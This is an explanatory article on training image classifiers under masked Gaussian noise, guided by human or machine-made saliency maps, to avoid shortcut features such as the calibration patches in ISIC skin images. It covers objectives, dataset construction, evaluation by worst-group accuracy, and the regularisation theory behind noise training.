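# Training on average noise instead of worst-case attacks, with human saliency maps marking what a model may use

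## Shortcuts, masks and perturbations

Training under masked noise teaches a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images, to disregard parts of its input. People mark the regions of each training image that are irrelevant to its label, and the record of these marks is called a human saliency map. The training program adds random noise to the marked regions, and the network must still give the right label. The method belongs to a family known as learning from explanations, in which every training example has both a label and an annotation of which parts of the input justify it. Related methods use more computation to search for the most damaging change to the marked regions instead of drawing one at random, and much of the research concerns how much less effective random noise is.

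A collection of skin photographs illustrates the problem the method addresses. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes close-up images of moles and other lesions, and researchers train networks on them to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses 21,654 of these images, of which 2,282 are malignant. About half of the benign images show a colourful patch beside the lesion, and none of the malignant images do. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, describe the patches as colour calibration charts and report them in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images they downloaded. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) counts 9,209 in 19,370. On that count, the rule "if there is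 a patch, answer benign" applies to 43 per cent of the whole collection and is always correct for those images, even though it uses no information about the lesion.

To see whether a network would adopt such a rule, Nauta and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard network, and then edited the test images. They pasted patches into 361 malignant images without covering the lesions. The network's answer changed from malignant to benign on 69.5 per cent of them, and its sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it detects, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. When they painted artificial skin over the patches in benign images, the share the network correctly called benign fell from 0.999 to 0.788, so it had also learned something about lesions. The network in *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* had learned less, since it classified benign images no better than chance without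 the patches. The problem persists in newer models. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a small classifier on top of a frozen vision-language model. Inserting a patch made it misclassify 74.9 per cent of the malignant images it had previously classified correctly. Removing training images with patches and retraining the small classifier reduced this only to 59.9 per cent.

### Why labels do not rule out the patch

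The patch is a *shortcut*, or spurious feature: a part of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. The lesion is the *core region*. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a compact formal version. Split the input z into a core part and a spurious part, and let y be the label. Then

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment},$$

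where ⊥ stands for statistical independence and the vertical bar for "given". Someone who knew everything about the lesion in an ISIC image could still improve a guess at its label by checking for a patch. In a clinic whose staff photograph every lesion next to a chart, the check would add nothing.

Half of this definition concerns deployment, and the training labels hold no information about that. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. Each training image shows either a star, always in the top right or bottom left, or a moon, always in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. A small fully connected network learned position. It did well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance once position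 no longer matched the class. More test images of the first kind would not have exposed this, because all three rules give the same answers on them. Only the people who set the task know that they meant shape, since the labels fit the other two rules equally well.

Training can resolve the ambiguity in favour of a shortcut rather than the intended rule, as LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved for a two-layer network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The true label depends on whether two input coordinates differ in sign. A third coordinate agrees with the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples, and the network learns that one first. If λ shrinks fast enough as the number of coordinates grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0 on the others. Without the shortcut, roughly the same amount of data would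 have been enough to learn the true rule. The theorem covers only this extreme case. For a fixed λ, the paper has preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

A mask marks which input features are relevant, information that the labels don't contain. It gives each feature, here each pixel, a number between 0 and 1. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) sets out the convention that 1 means fully irrelevant and 0 means fully relevant. In ISIC, the mask is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. A program drew these masks from the patches' unusual colours, while other datasets depend on human annotators. Two networks may agree on every training label even though one uses the lesion and the other uses the patch. Changing the pixels where the mask is 1 changes the second network's answer but not the first's,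 and training can use that difference.

However, a mask can only mark a location. The artificial shortcuts in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) include a colour cast over the entire image that correlates with the class. Every region of such an image contains the shortcut, so a mask that covered all of it would also cover the object.

### The masked objective

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make a *loss* small. The loss ℓ measures how bad the prediction f(x; θ) is for an image x with correct label y. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is the ordinary procedure of searching for the θ with the lowest average loss over the unmodified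 training examples. On ISIC, a network can lower that average by using the patch in images that have one and the lesion in the rest.

A *perturbation* is a change added to the input. An *adversarial example* is a perturbed input that is very close to the original but that the network gets wrong. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat defence against such inputs as an optimisation problem. They fix a set of allowed perturbations, find the one with the highest loss for each example, and choose the network's parameters θ so that this highest loss is small on average.

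Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, put the mask into this scheme. Their objective is

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big\{\ell\big(f(x_n;\theta),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\varepsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+\varepsilon\odot m_n;\theta),y_n\big)\Big\}.$$

The sum runs over the N training examples, and xₙ, yₙ and mₙ are the image, label and mask of example n. The first term is the clean loss. In the second, ε is a perturbation with one entry per pixel, ‖ε‖∞ is its largest absolute entry, and the budget κ is the most that any pixel may change. The operator ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so a pixel with mask value 0 stays unchanged. The weight α sets the importance of the second term relative to the first, and θ* is the set of parameters that minimizes the total.

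In an image of four pixels with brightness (0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9), mask (0, 0, 1, 1) and κ = 0.3, the first two pixels are fixed, the third may take any value from 0.2 to 0.8, and the fourth any value from 0.6 to 1.2. The second term is α times the highest loss in that rectangle. With κ = 1 and brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the allowed set includes everything the masked region could show, so a low loss throughout that set means that the network gives the right label whatever the region shows. With κ = 0, the second term is α times the first, so the objective reduces to ERM, as it also does when α = 0. An ISIC image without a patch has an empty mask, so its objective is the clean loss multiplied by 1 + α.

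The maximum is hard to compute for a neural network. For a linear score, moving each masked pixel by κ in whichever direction increases the loss is enough to reach it. A neural network's loss, as a function of its input, has many separate peaks, and finding the highest one exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. *Reluplex* (2017), which presents a solver for proving properties of networks, shows that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

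Researchers therefore replace the maximum loss with something they can compute. Avg-Ex averages the losses from K random perturbations of the masked pixels, and PGD-Ex follows the gradient in small steps towards a high loss. Neither can overestimate the maximum, but random draws within the budget may miss it and PGD-Ex may stop at a lower peak. IBP-Ex calculates an upper bound on the loss across the allowed set, which can be higher than the true maximum. A gradient penalty uses no perturbations and instead adds to the loss the squared gradient of the output with respect to the masked pixels. This gradient is measured only at the training example, so it may not reveal much about the loss some distance away.

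### Resisting an attacker and ignoring a region

Setting every entry of the mask to 1 and dropping the clean loss turns the objective of Heo and colleagues into that of Mądry and colleagues, but the two have different purposes. Mądry and colleagues want a network that withstands an attacker who may alter any pixel, and they allow only changes that leave the picture looking the same to a person. Heo and colleagues want a network that ignores one region even when its contents change a great deal, which can happen without an attacker, for example when a clinic stops using colour charts. Their test on ISIC fits this aim because they replace the patch with its mean colour so that it resembles plain skin. This changes the pixel values a lot but still gives an ordinary photograph.

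Training a network to resist attacks can make it rely more on spurious features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) evaluated twenty networks trained against attacks on the whole image, using five benchmarks, and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did. The paper explains this through an analysis of linear regression, in which the attacker can change the input only by a limited amount. If the model uses only core features, the attacker can concentrate the whole change on them and leave the spurious features intact. Spurious features are poorer predictors, but a model that uses both kinds forces the attacker to spread the change across more features.

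The argument holds for limits on the total size of the change (the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms). Under a separate limit for each feature, such as κ, the attacker can corrupt every feature at once, and in the linear model the effect appears only when the spurious features vary on a larger scale than the core ones. A mask should reverse the incentive, since it confines perturbations to the region that people want the network to ignore. Results about attacks on the whole image therefore do not transfer directly to masked training, or vice versa.

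### Average and worst-group accuracy

Accuracy on an ordinary test set is a poor measure of shortcut use, because the test images contain the same shortcut. When Dembinsky and colleagues tightened the link between shortcut and class in their training data, an ordinary network scored higher on test images with the same link and lower on images where the shortcut was random. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, split the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute, and report the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. Suppose a skin classifier produces these results on 1,000 images:

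| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| Benign, no patch | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Malignant | 100 | 40 | 40% |

It classifies 890 images correctly, an accuracy of 89 per cent, but its mean accuracy across the three groups is 76.7 per cent and its worst-group accuracy is 40 per cent. Gaps of this size occur in practice. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues report that ERM reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on average there and 60.0 per cent on the worst group.

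For ISIC, Heo and colleagues report ERM accuracies of 96.5 per cent on benign lesions with a patch, 55.9 on benign lesions without one and 79.6 on malignant lesions. Their average accuracy of 77.3 is the mean of those three figures, which gives each group equal weight regardless of size. Their worst-group accuracy is the lowest group accuracy in each run, averaged over three runs. Because the worst group may change from run to run, this figure can be lower than any single group's average. If one group scores 50 and then 70 while another scores 70 and then 50, both groups average 60, but the worst-group accuracy is 50.

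ISIC also contains no malignant lesions with a patch, so accuracy can't be reported for the group in which an error would harm a patient. A network could do reasonably well on all three existing groups and still call a malignant lesion benign when a patch lies next to it. Nauta and colleagues had to paste patches into images of malignant lesions to measure that error.

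## Where human saliency maps come from and what they say

The training objective requires a mask for every training image. Heo and colleagues list the labour of marking irrelevant regions by hand as a limitation of their method, but in at least three of their four datasets nobody marked the regions by hand. In Decoy-MNIST, a synthetic set that joins each handwritten digit to a coloured block, the mask follows from how a program assembled the image. In ISIC, a colour rule found the patches. For the ImageNet photographs, a neural network drew the masks, and people only voted on whether what it had picked out belonged to the object.

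### Drawing, looking and clicking

The most direct method is to show people an image and ask them to mark the parts that support its label. *VISER* (Dowling, Piland and colleagues, 2026) uses such maps for a security task, telling a living eye from a printout, a glass eye or another fake. Several people annotated each iris photograph, and each pixel's value is the share of them who marked it, so a spot circled by three of four annotators gets 0.75. The map also depends on the instructions. Annotators had to highlight five regions per image, and Dowling and colleagues think it plausible that some marked unimportant features to reach that number, or that five regions were too few for some images.

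An eye tracker asks for no marks. It records fixations, the points where a person's gaze rests, and software turns these into a map. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) describes the steps for a collection of 3,032 labelled chest X-ray samples from five radiologists. The software discards fixations shorter than 150 milliseconds, which the paper treats as too short for a person to process what is there. It then places a bell-shaped bump on each remaining fixation and adds the bumps up. Before rescaling, the value at pixel p is

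$$h(p)=\sum_i t_i\exp\left(-\frac{\|p-q_i\|^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where qᵢ and tᵢ are the position and duration of fixation i. The width s is one degree of visual angle, roughly a little finger at arm's length. Suppose a radiologist looks at a shadow in the lung for 600 milliseconds and at a hospital's metal tag for 200. The tag then gets a peak a third as high as the shadow's, although it has no bearing on the diagnosis. The same collection has hand-placed ellipses around the abnormalities, and these would leave the tag out.

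Eye tracking needs special equipment and participants who can attend in person. In a recent example, *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), people answered questions about charts, counted objects and searched pictures in 7,109 trials. They could zoom in around the point they were looking at and leave markers there to keep count. Image collections with human saliency maps are still much smaller than ordinary ones. One experiment with such maps in *Divisive Decisions* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) used 1,828 chest X-rays for training and 165,305 for testing.

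Collecting saliency data with a mouse is cheaper than eye tracking because it works over the web. *OpenSAL360* (2026) lists several interfaces for this, including SALICON and BubbleView. In one common design, participants see a blurred picture and use the mouse to reveal parts of it. The participant's task matters as much as the device. *RClicks* (2024) distinguishes free viewing, where observers look wherever they like, from clicking to select a particular object, and rejects fixations as a substitute for such clicks. A viewer may look longest at a face in the background of a photograph labelled "bicycle".

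Dowling and colleagues compared several sources of saliency maps on the same irises. They trained one type of network with each kind of map, using a loss that pulls the network's saliency towards the map, and tested it on a type of fake absent from training. They repeated this for seven types of fake, with twelve runs each. At a threshold that rejects 1 per cent of real eyes, the network trained without maps accepted 77.8 per cent of the fakes on average. Gaze maps lowered this rate by 8.2 to 10.6 percentage points, depending on how the software cleaned the recordings. Hand-drawn maps raised it by 1.1 to 2.5 points, and masks from an automatic iris segmenter raised it by 1.2.

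The result favours gaze but isn't conclusive. The drawn maps came from an earlier study, whose five-region rule could explain part of the difference. The results also varied widely between types of fake, with a 95 per cent interval of 42 to 93 per cent around the best method's pooled error. Dowling and colleagues ask for tests in other domains before anyone generalises.

### Rules for a known artefact

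When an irrelevant feature looks the same in every image, a program can find it. To make the ISIC masks, Rieger and colleagues first used the standard SLIC algorithm to divide each photograph into segments of similar colour. A calibration patch usually became its own segment. They then filtered for segments whose average colour differed substantially from what the paper calls "typical caucasian skin tone". This takes no annotation time, but the filter is specific to this collection and could flag the skin itself in photographs of darker skin.

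Heo and colleagues expect that masks can be made automatically wherever the irrelevant feature occurs systematically or is easy to recognise. In their leaf photographs, the systematic feature is the nutrient solution around the leaf, which earlier researchers had found that networks used when telling healthy leaves from infected ones. The mask is therefore 1, meaning irrelevant, everywhere except on the leaf. Rules can also mark words. Rieger and colleagues used one to assign zero importance to gendered words in a text classifier.

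A rule like this can mark only a shortcut that someone has already discovered. Heo and colleagues point out that the ISIC masks identify the patch but not every spurious correlation in the data. The images with patches also show the lesion at a consistently smaller scale, which may make them easier to classify even for a network that ignores the patch.

### Salient ImageNet-1M: votes on neurons

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and its shortcuts differ from class to class, so no single rule would find them. For 232 of these classes, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked people about a network's neurons instead of individual photographs. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the procedure to all 1,000 classes and called the result Salient ImageNet-1M.

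They began with a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that had gone through training against attacks on the whole image. Its last layer before the class scores has 2,048 neurons, and in networks trained this way a neuron often responds to something a person can name, such as wires or open ground. For class i, the importance of neuron j is

$$IV_{i,j}=\bar r_j(i)\,w_{i,j},$$

where r̄ⱼ(i) is the neuron's average activation over the training images that the network assigns to class i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to the score of that class. The product is the neuron's average contribution to the score. The five neurons with the highest values went forward for each class, which gives 5,000 class-feature pairs.

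Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged each pair. One panel described the class with a definition, links and three photographs. The other showed the five images that activated the neuron most, with heatmaps of where it responded and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly. The altered versions help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. Workers chose whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason and a confidence rating. A pair counted as core if at least three workers chose the main object, and as spurious if at least three chose either of the other answers.

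The votes produced 4,370 core pairs and 630 spurious ones. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. Each label applies to a pair of class and neuron, so the same neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, one neuron that probably responds to mountains is spurious for marmot, ski and Alpine ibex, but core for volcano and valley.

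The mask for an image is the neuron's activation map, not an outline drawn by a person. The map records the network's response at each position of a coarse grid, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and enlarged to the size of the photograph. If a class has several core neurons, the core mask takes the highest of their values at each pixel. These masks have soft edges, and Singla and Feizi note that they may not cover the whole feature. Singla and colleagues therefore widened the core masks for their tests by repeatedly replacing each pixel's value with the highest value nearby. Fifteen rounds with a square five pixels wide can push an edge outwards by up to 30 pixels, in images 224 pixels wide.

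A vote based on five images is useful only if the neuron highlights the same thing in hundreds of others. To check this, Singla and colleagues took, for each pair of class and neuron, the 260 images of the class that activated the neuron most, about a fifth of the class. Five workers saw heatmaps for 15 of these images: the five with the lowest activations and ten drawn at random from the rest. They judged whether the heatmaps focused on the same visual attribute.

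| Pairs | Total | Validated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 4,370 | 4,216 | 96.48% |
| Spurious | 630 | 547 | 86.83% |
| All | 5,000 | 4,763 | 95.26% |

The 4,216 core pairs, with 260 images each, give 1,096,160 validated core masks, the "1M" in the name, across 565,950 different photographs. Workers saw fewer than 6 per cent of those masks, and they judged only whether the heatmaps agreed with one another, not whether any of them traced the object accurately. The check covers only the top 260 images for each pair, but the training set also includes masks for lower-ranked photographs, which Singla and colleagues warn may be worse.

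This division of labour makes the dataset affordable. Workers earned $0.10 per vote, or about $8 an hour, so each vote took about 45 seconds. The 768 classes added in 2022 needed five votes on each of 3,840 pairs, or 19,200 votes in total. At those rates, the votes took about 240 hours and cost $1,920, excluding the marketplace's fees and the later check of the heatmaps. At the same speed and pay, having one person mark a region in each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would take about 16,000 hours and cost about $128,000, and careful outlining would probably take longer.

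The saving limits coverage, because people could only vote on features that this network had learned and that ranked among its top five for the class. In the original 232 classes, spurious features were more common at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, so a longer list would probably have turned up more. Singla and Feizi add that the method may miss signals with no location in the image, such as a person's gender.

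### Irrelevant, relevant or merely looked at

These procedures all produce a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, but the numbers have different meanings. An *irrelevance map*, such as the mask of a patch in ISIC, marks something the network should ignore but doesn't show whether the other pixels are relevant. A *relevance map* marks everything the network may use, so all other pixels count as irrelevant. The core masks c of Salient ImageNet-1M are used as relevance maps when the noise mask is 1 − c. A *gaze map* records only where people looked.

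Take a photograph of a drake, the male duck, on a pond with reeds behind it. Singla and Feizi found that an ordinary network relied heavily on spurious features such as water for this class, and much less on core ones such as the bird's head. Suppose an annotator marks the water as irrelevant, another outlines the whole bird as relevant, and an eye tracker records viewers who look mostly at the head and sometimes at the reeds. With invented gaze values, the masks for noise training are:

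| Part of the image | Irrelevance map (m) | Relevance map (1 − c) | Inverted gaze map (1 − h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Body | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Water | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reeds | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The mask scales the noise, so with σ = 0.25 a pixel of water gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 under the irrelevance map and 0.225 under the inverted gaze map. If reeds accompany drakes in the training data, the network can still use them under the irrelevance map. The relevance map puts noise on the reeds too, and on any unanticipated shortcut outside the bird. However, the outline must be complete, because a core mask that covered only the head would put noise on the plumage.

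The inverted gaze map puts more noise on the duck's body than on the reeds, although the body is part of the duck. The error is to treat regions nobody looked at as irrelevant. One reason they may be relevant, given by Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) in *AutoFocus-IL*, is that people often look at a single point while taking in the surroundings through peripheral vision. Piland and colleagues nevertheless use both human maps, some of them from eye tracking, and their inverses. One of their methods trains the network's saliency for the correct class to match the human map and its saliency for the wrong class to match the inverse.

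Images without annotations also need a default map. An irrelevance map can be left at 0, which adds no noise. A relevance map left at 0 would add noise to the entire photograph, so Singla and colleagues set c to 1 everywhere when the core region is unknown.

Even a careful relevance map depends on what its makers count as relevant. Singla and Feizi define a core feature as one that is always part of the object. A flame is not part of a matchstick, so it is spurious for that class. Yet Singla and colleagues show a photograph in which most of the matchstick is outside the frame and the flame leads their network to the right answer. In classes where core and spurious features had opposite effects, they found that the spurious ones did harm 85 per cent of the time. In the remaining minority of these classes, removing the spurious features could reduce accuracy.

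### Maps from vision-language models

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, are rapidly removing the need for people to annotate masks. Two studies from 2025 compared machine-made maps with human supervision, and their results support a narrower conclusion.

Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, used a model called WeCLIP+ to map the digit in images of handwritten digits. They gave it the word "digit" for the foreground and words such as "background" and "dark" for the rest. They then trained a small classifier to match its saliency to these maps. The images came from DecoyMNIST, where a grey patch at the border reveals the class (Heo and colleagues use a different version), and ColoredMNIST, where each digit has its own colour during training and the colours are reversed in the test. They compared their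 method with a gradient penalty, the penalty of Rieger and colleagues, and concept distillation, which relies on example images that people collect to illustrate a concept.

| Training method | DecoyMNIST accuracy | ColoredMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8% | 0.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| Penalty of Rieger and colleagues | 97.2% | 31.0% |
| Concept distillation | 98.9% | 50.9% |
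| Maps from text prompts | 96.2% | 64.9% |

The generated maps came last among the four remedies on DecoyMNIST, though close behind the others, and first on ColoredMNIST by 14 points. Both experiments still relied on human knowledge. For DecoyMNIST, the background prompts included "corner", "patch" and "corner patch", so the people writing them already knew the shortcut. For ColoredMNIST, Yang and colleagues reduced each map to a thin band along the digit's outline because they wanted the classifier to use shape. The methods also differ in their loss functions, so the comparison can't separate the quality of the maps from the quality of the training. The model saved people the work of marking each image, but only on two simple synthetic datasets.

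Gong and colleagues tried something harder, training a driving program and a robot arm to imitate recorded demonstrations. In this setting, a shortcut is anything in view that happens to accompany an expert's action. Their system first gives a vision-language model 25 frames from a demonstration and prompts it to summarise the task and list the objects that might appear. An object detector finds those objects in every frame, and a matching algorithm tracks them over time. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the system gives the vision-language model the new frame and the expert's action, and the model selects the objects that matter for that action. For example, it should select a pedestrian on the road but not one on the pavement. The map places a bump on each selected object, plus fainter and wider bumps where it was in the previous four frames.

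In a driving simulator, training with these machine-made maps scored 62.4 on routes from the training data and 30.2 on new ones, compared with 47.8 and 12.2 for plain imitation. The best methods that used recordings of human gaze scored about 2.2 and 1.7 points lower than the new method. Those margins are smaller than the standard errors of the new method's scores, 3.9 and 2.8, so the machine-made maps appear to have done about as well as human gaze. Much of the gain came from how the system drew its maps. Without the bumps from earlier frames, the scores fell to 49.8 and 16.0, well below the best gaze-based methods, even though the same model had chosen the objects.

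On the real robot arm, the maps raised the number of successful attempts from 8 to 28 out of 40 across four versions of two tasks. Gong and colleagues had no human gaze recordings for the arm, so this result compares machine-made maps only with no maps. The off-the-shelf detector also failed to find the robot's gripper, so they had to fine-tune a second detector for it. The model assesses importance only when the set of visible objects changes, so if a pedestrian already in view steps off the pavement, the map may still mark them as irrelevant.

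## Training on the average loss under masked noise

Once every image has a mask, Avg-Ex needs little beyond ordinary training. Heo and colleagues write its objective as

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big\{\ell\big(f(x_n;\theta),y_n\big)+\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell\big(f(x_n+\varepsilon_j\odot m_n;\theta),y_n\big)\Big\},\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The expression on the right means that every entry of εⱼ is an independent draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For one example, a training step runs as follows:

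1. Take the image x, its label y and its mask m, and compute the clean loss.
2. Draw K noise vectors, each with one entry per pixel.
3. Multiply each vector by the mask, entry by entry.
4. Add each result to x, which gives K noisy copies of the image.
5. Compute the loss of every copy against the original label and average the K losses.
6. Add α times this average to the clean loss.
7. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to θ, and move θ a small distance against it.

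The earlier four-pixel image has brightness (0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9) and mask (0, 0, 1, 1). A noise draw with σ = 0.3 might be (0.41, −0.12, −0.20, 0.35). Multiplying it by the mask gives (0, 0, −0.20, 0.35), so the network receives (0.2, 0.7, 0.30, 1.25). The last pixel changes by more than 0.3 because σ sets the typical size of a change, not a limit. About a third of draws from a normal distribution lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, so σ is not interchangeable with the budget κ in the worst-case objective.

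### Why one draw per step is enough

Avg-Ex aims to lower the expected loss over all possible noise vectors. Nobody can compute that expectation exactly for a neural network, but training needs only its gradient, and for the usual losses

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[\ell(f(x+\varepsilon\odot m;\theta),y)\big]=\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f(x+\varepsilon\odot m;\theta),y)\big].$$

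The gradient from a single random draw is therefore an unbiased estimate of the desired gradient, meaning that the two are equal on average. A single step may go too far or not far enough in some direction, but these errors largely cancel over thousands of steps. Ordinary training relies on the same property when it estimates the gradient from a small batch of images.

The argument requires fresh noise at every step. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) describes this as the general practice, with a different random vector added each time an example is reused. If a program drew the noise once and stored it, it would only add K fixed noisy copies of each image to the training set, and a large network could memorise them.

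A larger K makes the gradient less erratic without changing its mean. Let v₁ be the variance of the gradient that comes from differences between examples, and v₂ the variance that comes from a single noise draw. For a batch of B randomly chosen examples, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(v_1+\frac{v_2}{K}\Big).$$

Drawing more noise per example reduces only the variance from the noise, while using more examples also reduces the variance from differences between examples. Each example requires 1 + K evaluations of the network, so a budget of P evaluations allows a batch of B = P/(1 + K) examples, and a larger K means a smaller batch. Two draws therefore beat one only if v₂, the noise variance, is more than twice v₁, the variance between examples. The best K is close to the square root of v₂/v₁, so ten draws would be best if v₂ were about a hundred times v₁.

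Extra draws bring Avg-Ex closer to the mean loss, not to the worst case. Suppose that the loss on a noisy image is 0.1 for 99 per cent of draws and 5 for the remaining 1 per cent. The mean is 0.149. With K = 1,000, the average usually falls within 0.03 of that mean, and raising K further brings it closer. The largest of the K losses would approach 5, since a hundred draws include at least one loss of 5 about 63 per cent of the time, but training on it would minimise a different objective.

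Heo and colleagues do not report the K they used for their Avg-Ex results. Singla and colleagues use a single draw in their ImageNet training. In *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) estimate a related penalty from noise in a network's weights. They also used one draw, after finding that a second made no difference to their results.

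### Counting forward and backward passes

A forward pass computes the network's output for an image, and a backward pass works back through the layers to compute gradients. The table gives the number of each per example in one training step.

| Training method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 |
| Avg-Ex, K = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Avg-Ex, K = 10 | 11 | 11 |
| PGD-Ex, seven steps | 9 | 9 |

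Heo and colleagues use seven steps for PGD-Ex. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass to find which way to move the masked pixels. The finished perturbation and the clean image then each need one forward and one backward pass. With one draw, Avg-Ex takes less than a quarter as many passes as PGD-Ex, but with ten draws it takes more than PGD-Ex does.

These counts do not measure running time. A graphics processor can handle the noisy copies together because they do not depend on one another, while each step of an attack has to wait for the previous one. But the backward passes inside the attack need gradients only for the pixels, not for the parameters. Heo and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown for PGD-Ex than its pass count suggests.

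Using noisy images in place of clean ones, rather than alongside them, avoids even the extra pass that K = 1 requires. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) add noise to entire images, without a mask, in one of every five epochs (runs through the training data). Training time did not change, and accuracy rose on both clean and corrupted images. The four-to-one ratio of clean to noisy epochs only loosely resembles Avg-Ex with α = 0.25, because they scale down the updates in noisy epochs to keep training stable, and they attribute part of the gain to the switching itself, which they think helps the search leave poor solutions.

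### What small noise penalises

The mean loss under noise hides a more familiar quantity, which a Taylor expansion brings out. Write δᵢ = mᵢεᵢ for the change in pixel i. For small changes,

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+\sum_i\delta_i\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_i\sum_j\delta_i\delta_j\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

Now average over the noise. Each δᵢ has mean zero, so the first sum disappears. Different pixels receive independent noise, so δᵢδⱼ also averages to zero unless i = j, in which case its mean is σ²mᵢ². What remains is

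$$\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[\ell(x+\varepsilon\odot m)\big]\approx \ell(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i m_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, derive the same formula without a mask. Where the loss is a straight slope, the noise raises it as often as it lowers it, so the effects cancel. Where it curves upwards, like the bottom of a valley, a move in either direction raises it. Small Gaussian noise therefore penalises upward curvature of the loss in the masked pixels.

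The penalty scales with the square of the mask, which shrinks mask values between 0 and 1. In the photograph of the drake, the reeds had a value of 0.4 and the duck's body 0.7 under the inverted gaze map, so their curvature is penalised at only 16 and 49 per cent of the full weight.

The first sum disappears only because the noise has mean zero. Wiemann and colleagues also study impulse noise, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with pure black or pure white. This moves each pixel towards mid-grey on average, which leaves a first-order term proportional to the sum of (½ − xᵢ)∂ℓ/∂xᵢ. They use an upper bound to justify calling this term a regularisation of the gradient, but the term itself can be negative. Clipping Gaussian noise to the valid range of brightness has a similar effect, because a nearly white pixel can then move far only towards black.

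### Bishop's result

For a squared-error loss ½(f − y)², the chain rule splits the curvature in two:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x_i^2}=\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2+(f-y)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The first part is never negative, and it is zero only when the output does not respond to a small change in pixel i. The second part can have either sign, and it vanishes when the network fits the label exactly. (Bishop prints an extra factor of ½ in front of this second part, which direct expansion doesn't produce. It has no effect on the conclusion.)

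Bishop showed that the second part of the penalty can be dropped when looking for the best network. Without noise, the function with the lowest squared error is the average label for each input. Small noise moves the best function away from that average by an amount of order σ². At the optimum, the factor f − y therefore averages to order σ². Because σ² also multiplies the whole penalty, the second part is of order σ⁴, which the expansion ignores. Individual labels may differ from the prediction as long as the differences average out. The argument assumes a lot of data and a network flexible enough to represent the average label. In a collection of photographs, where no image occurs twice with different labels, the differences average out in practice only if the network fits every training label closely.

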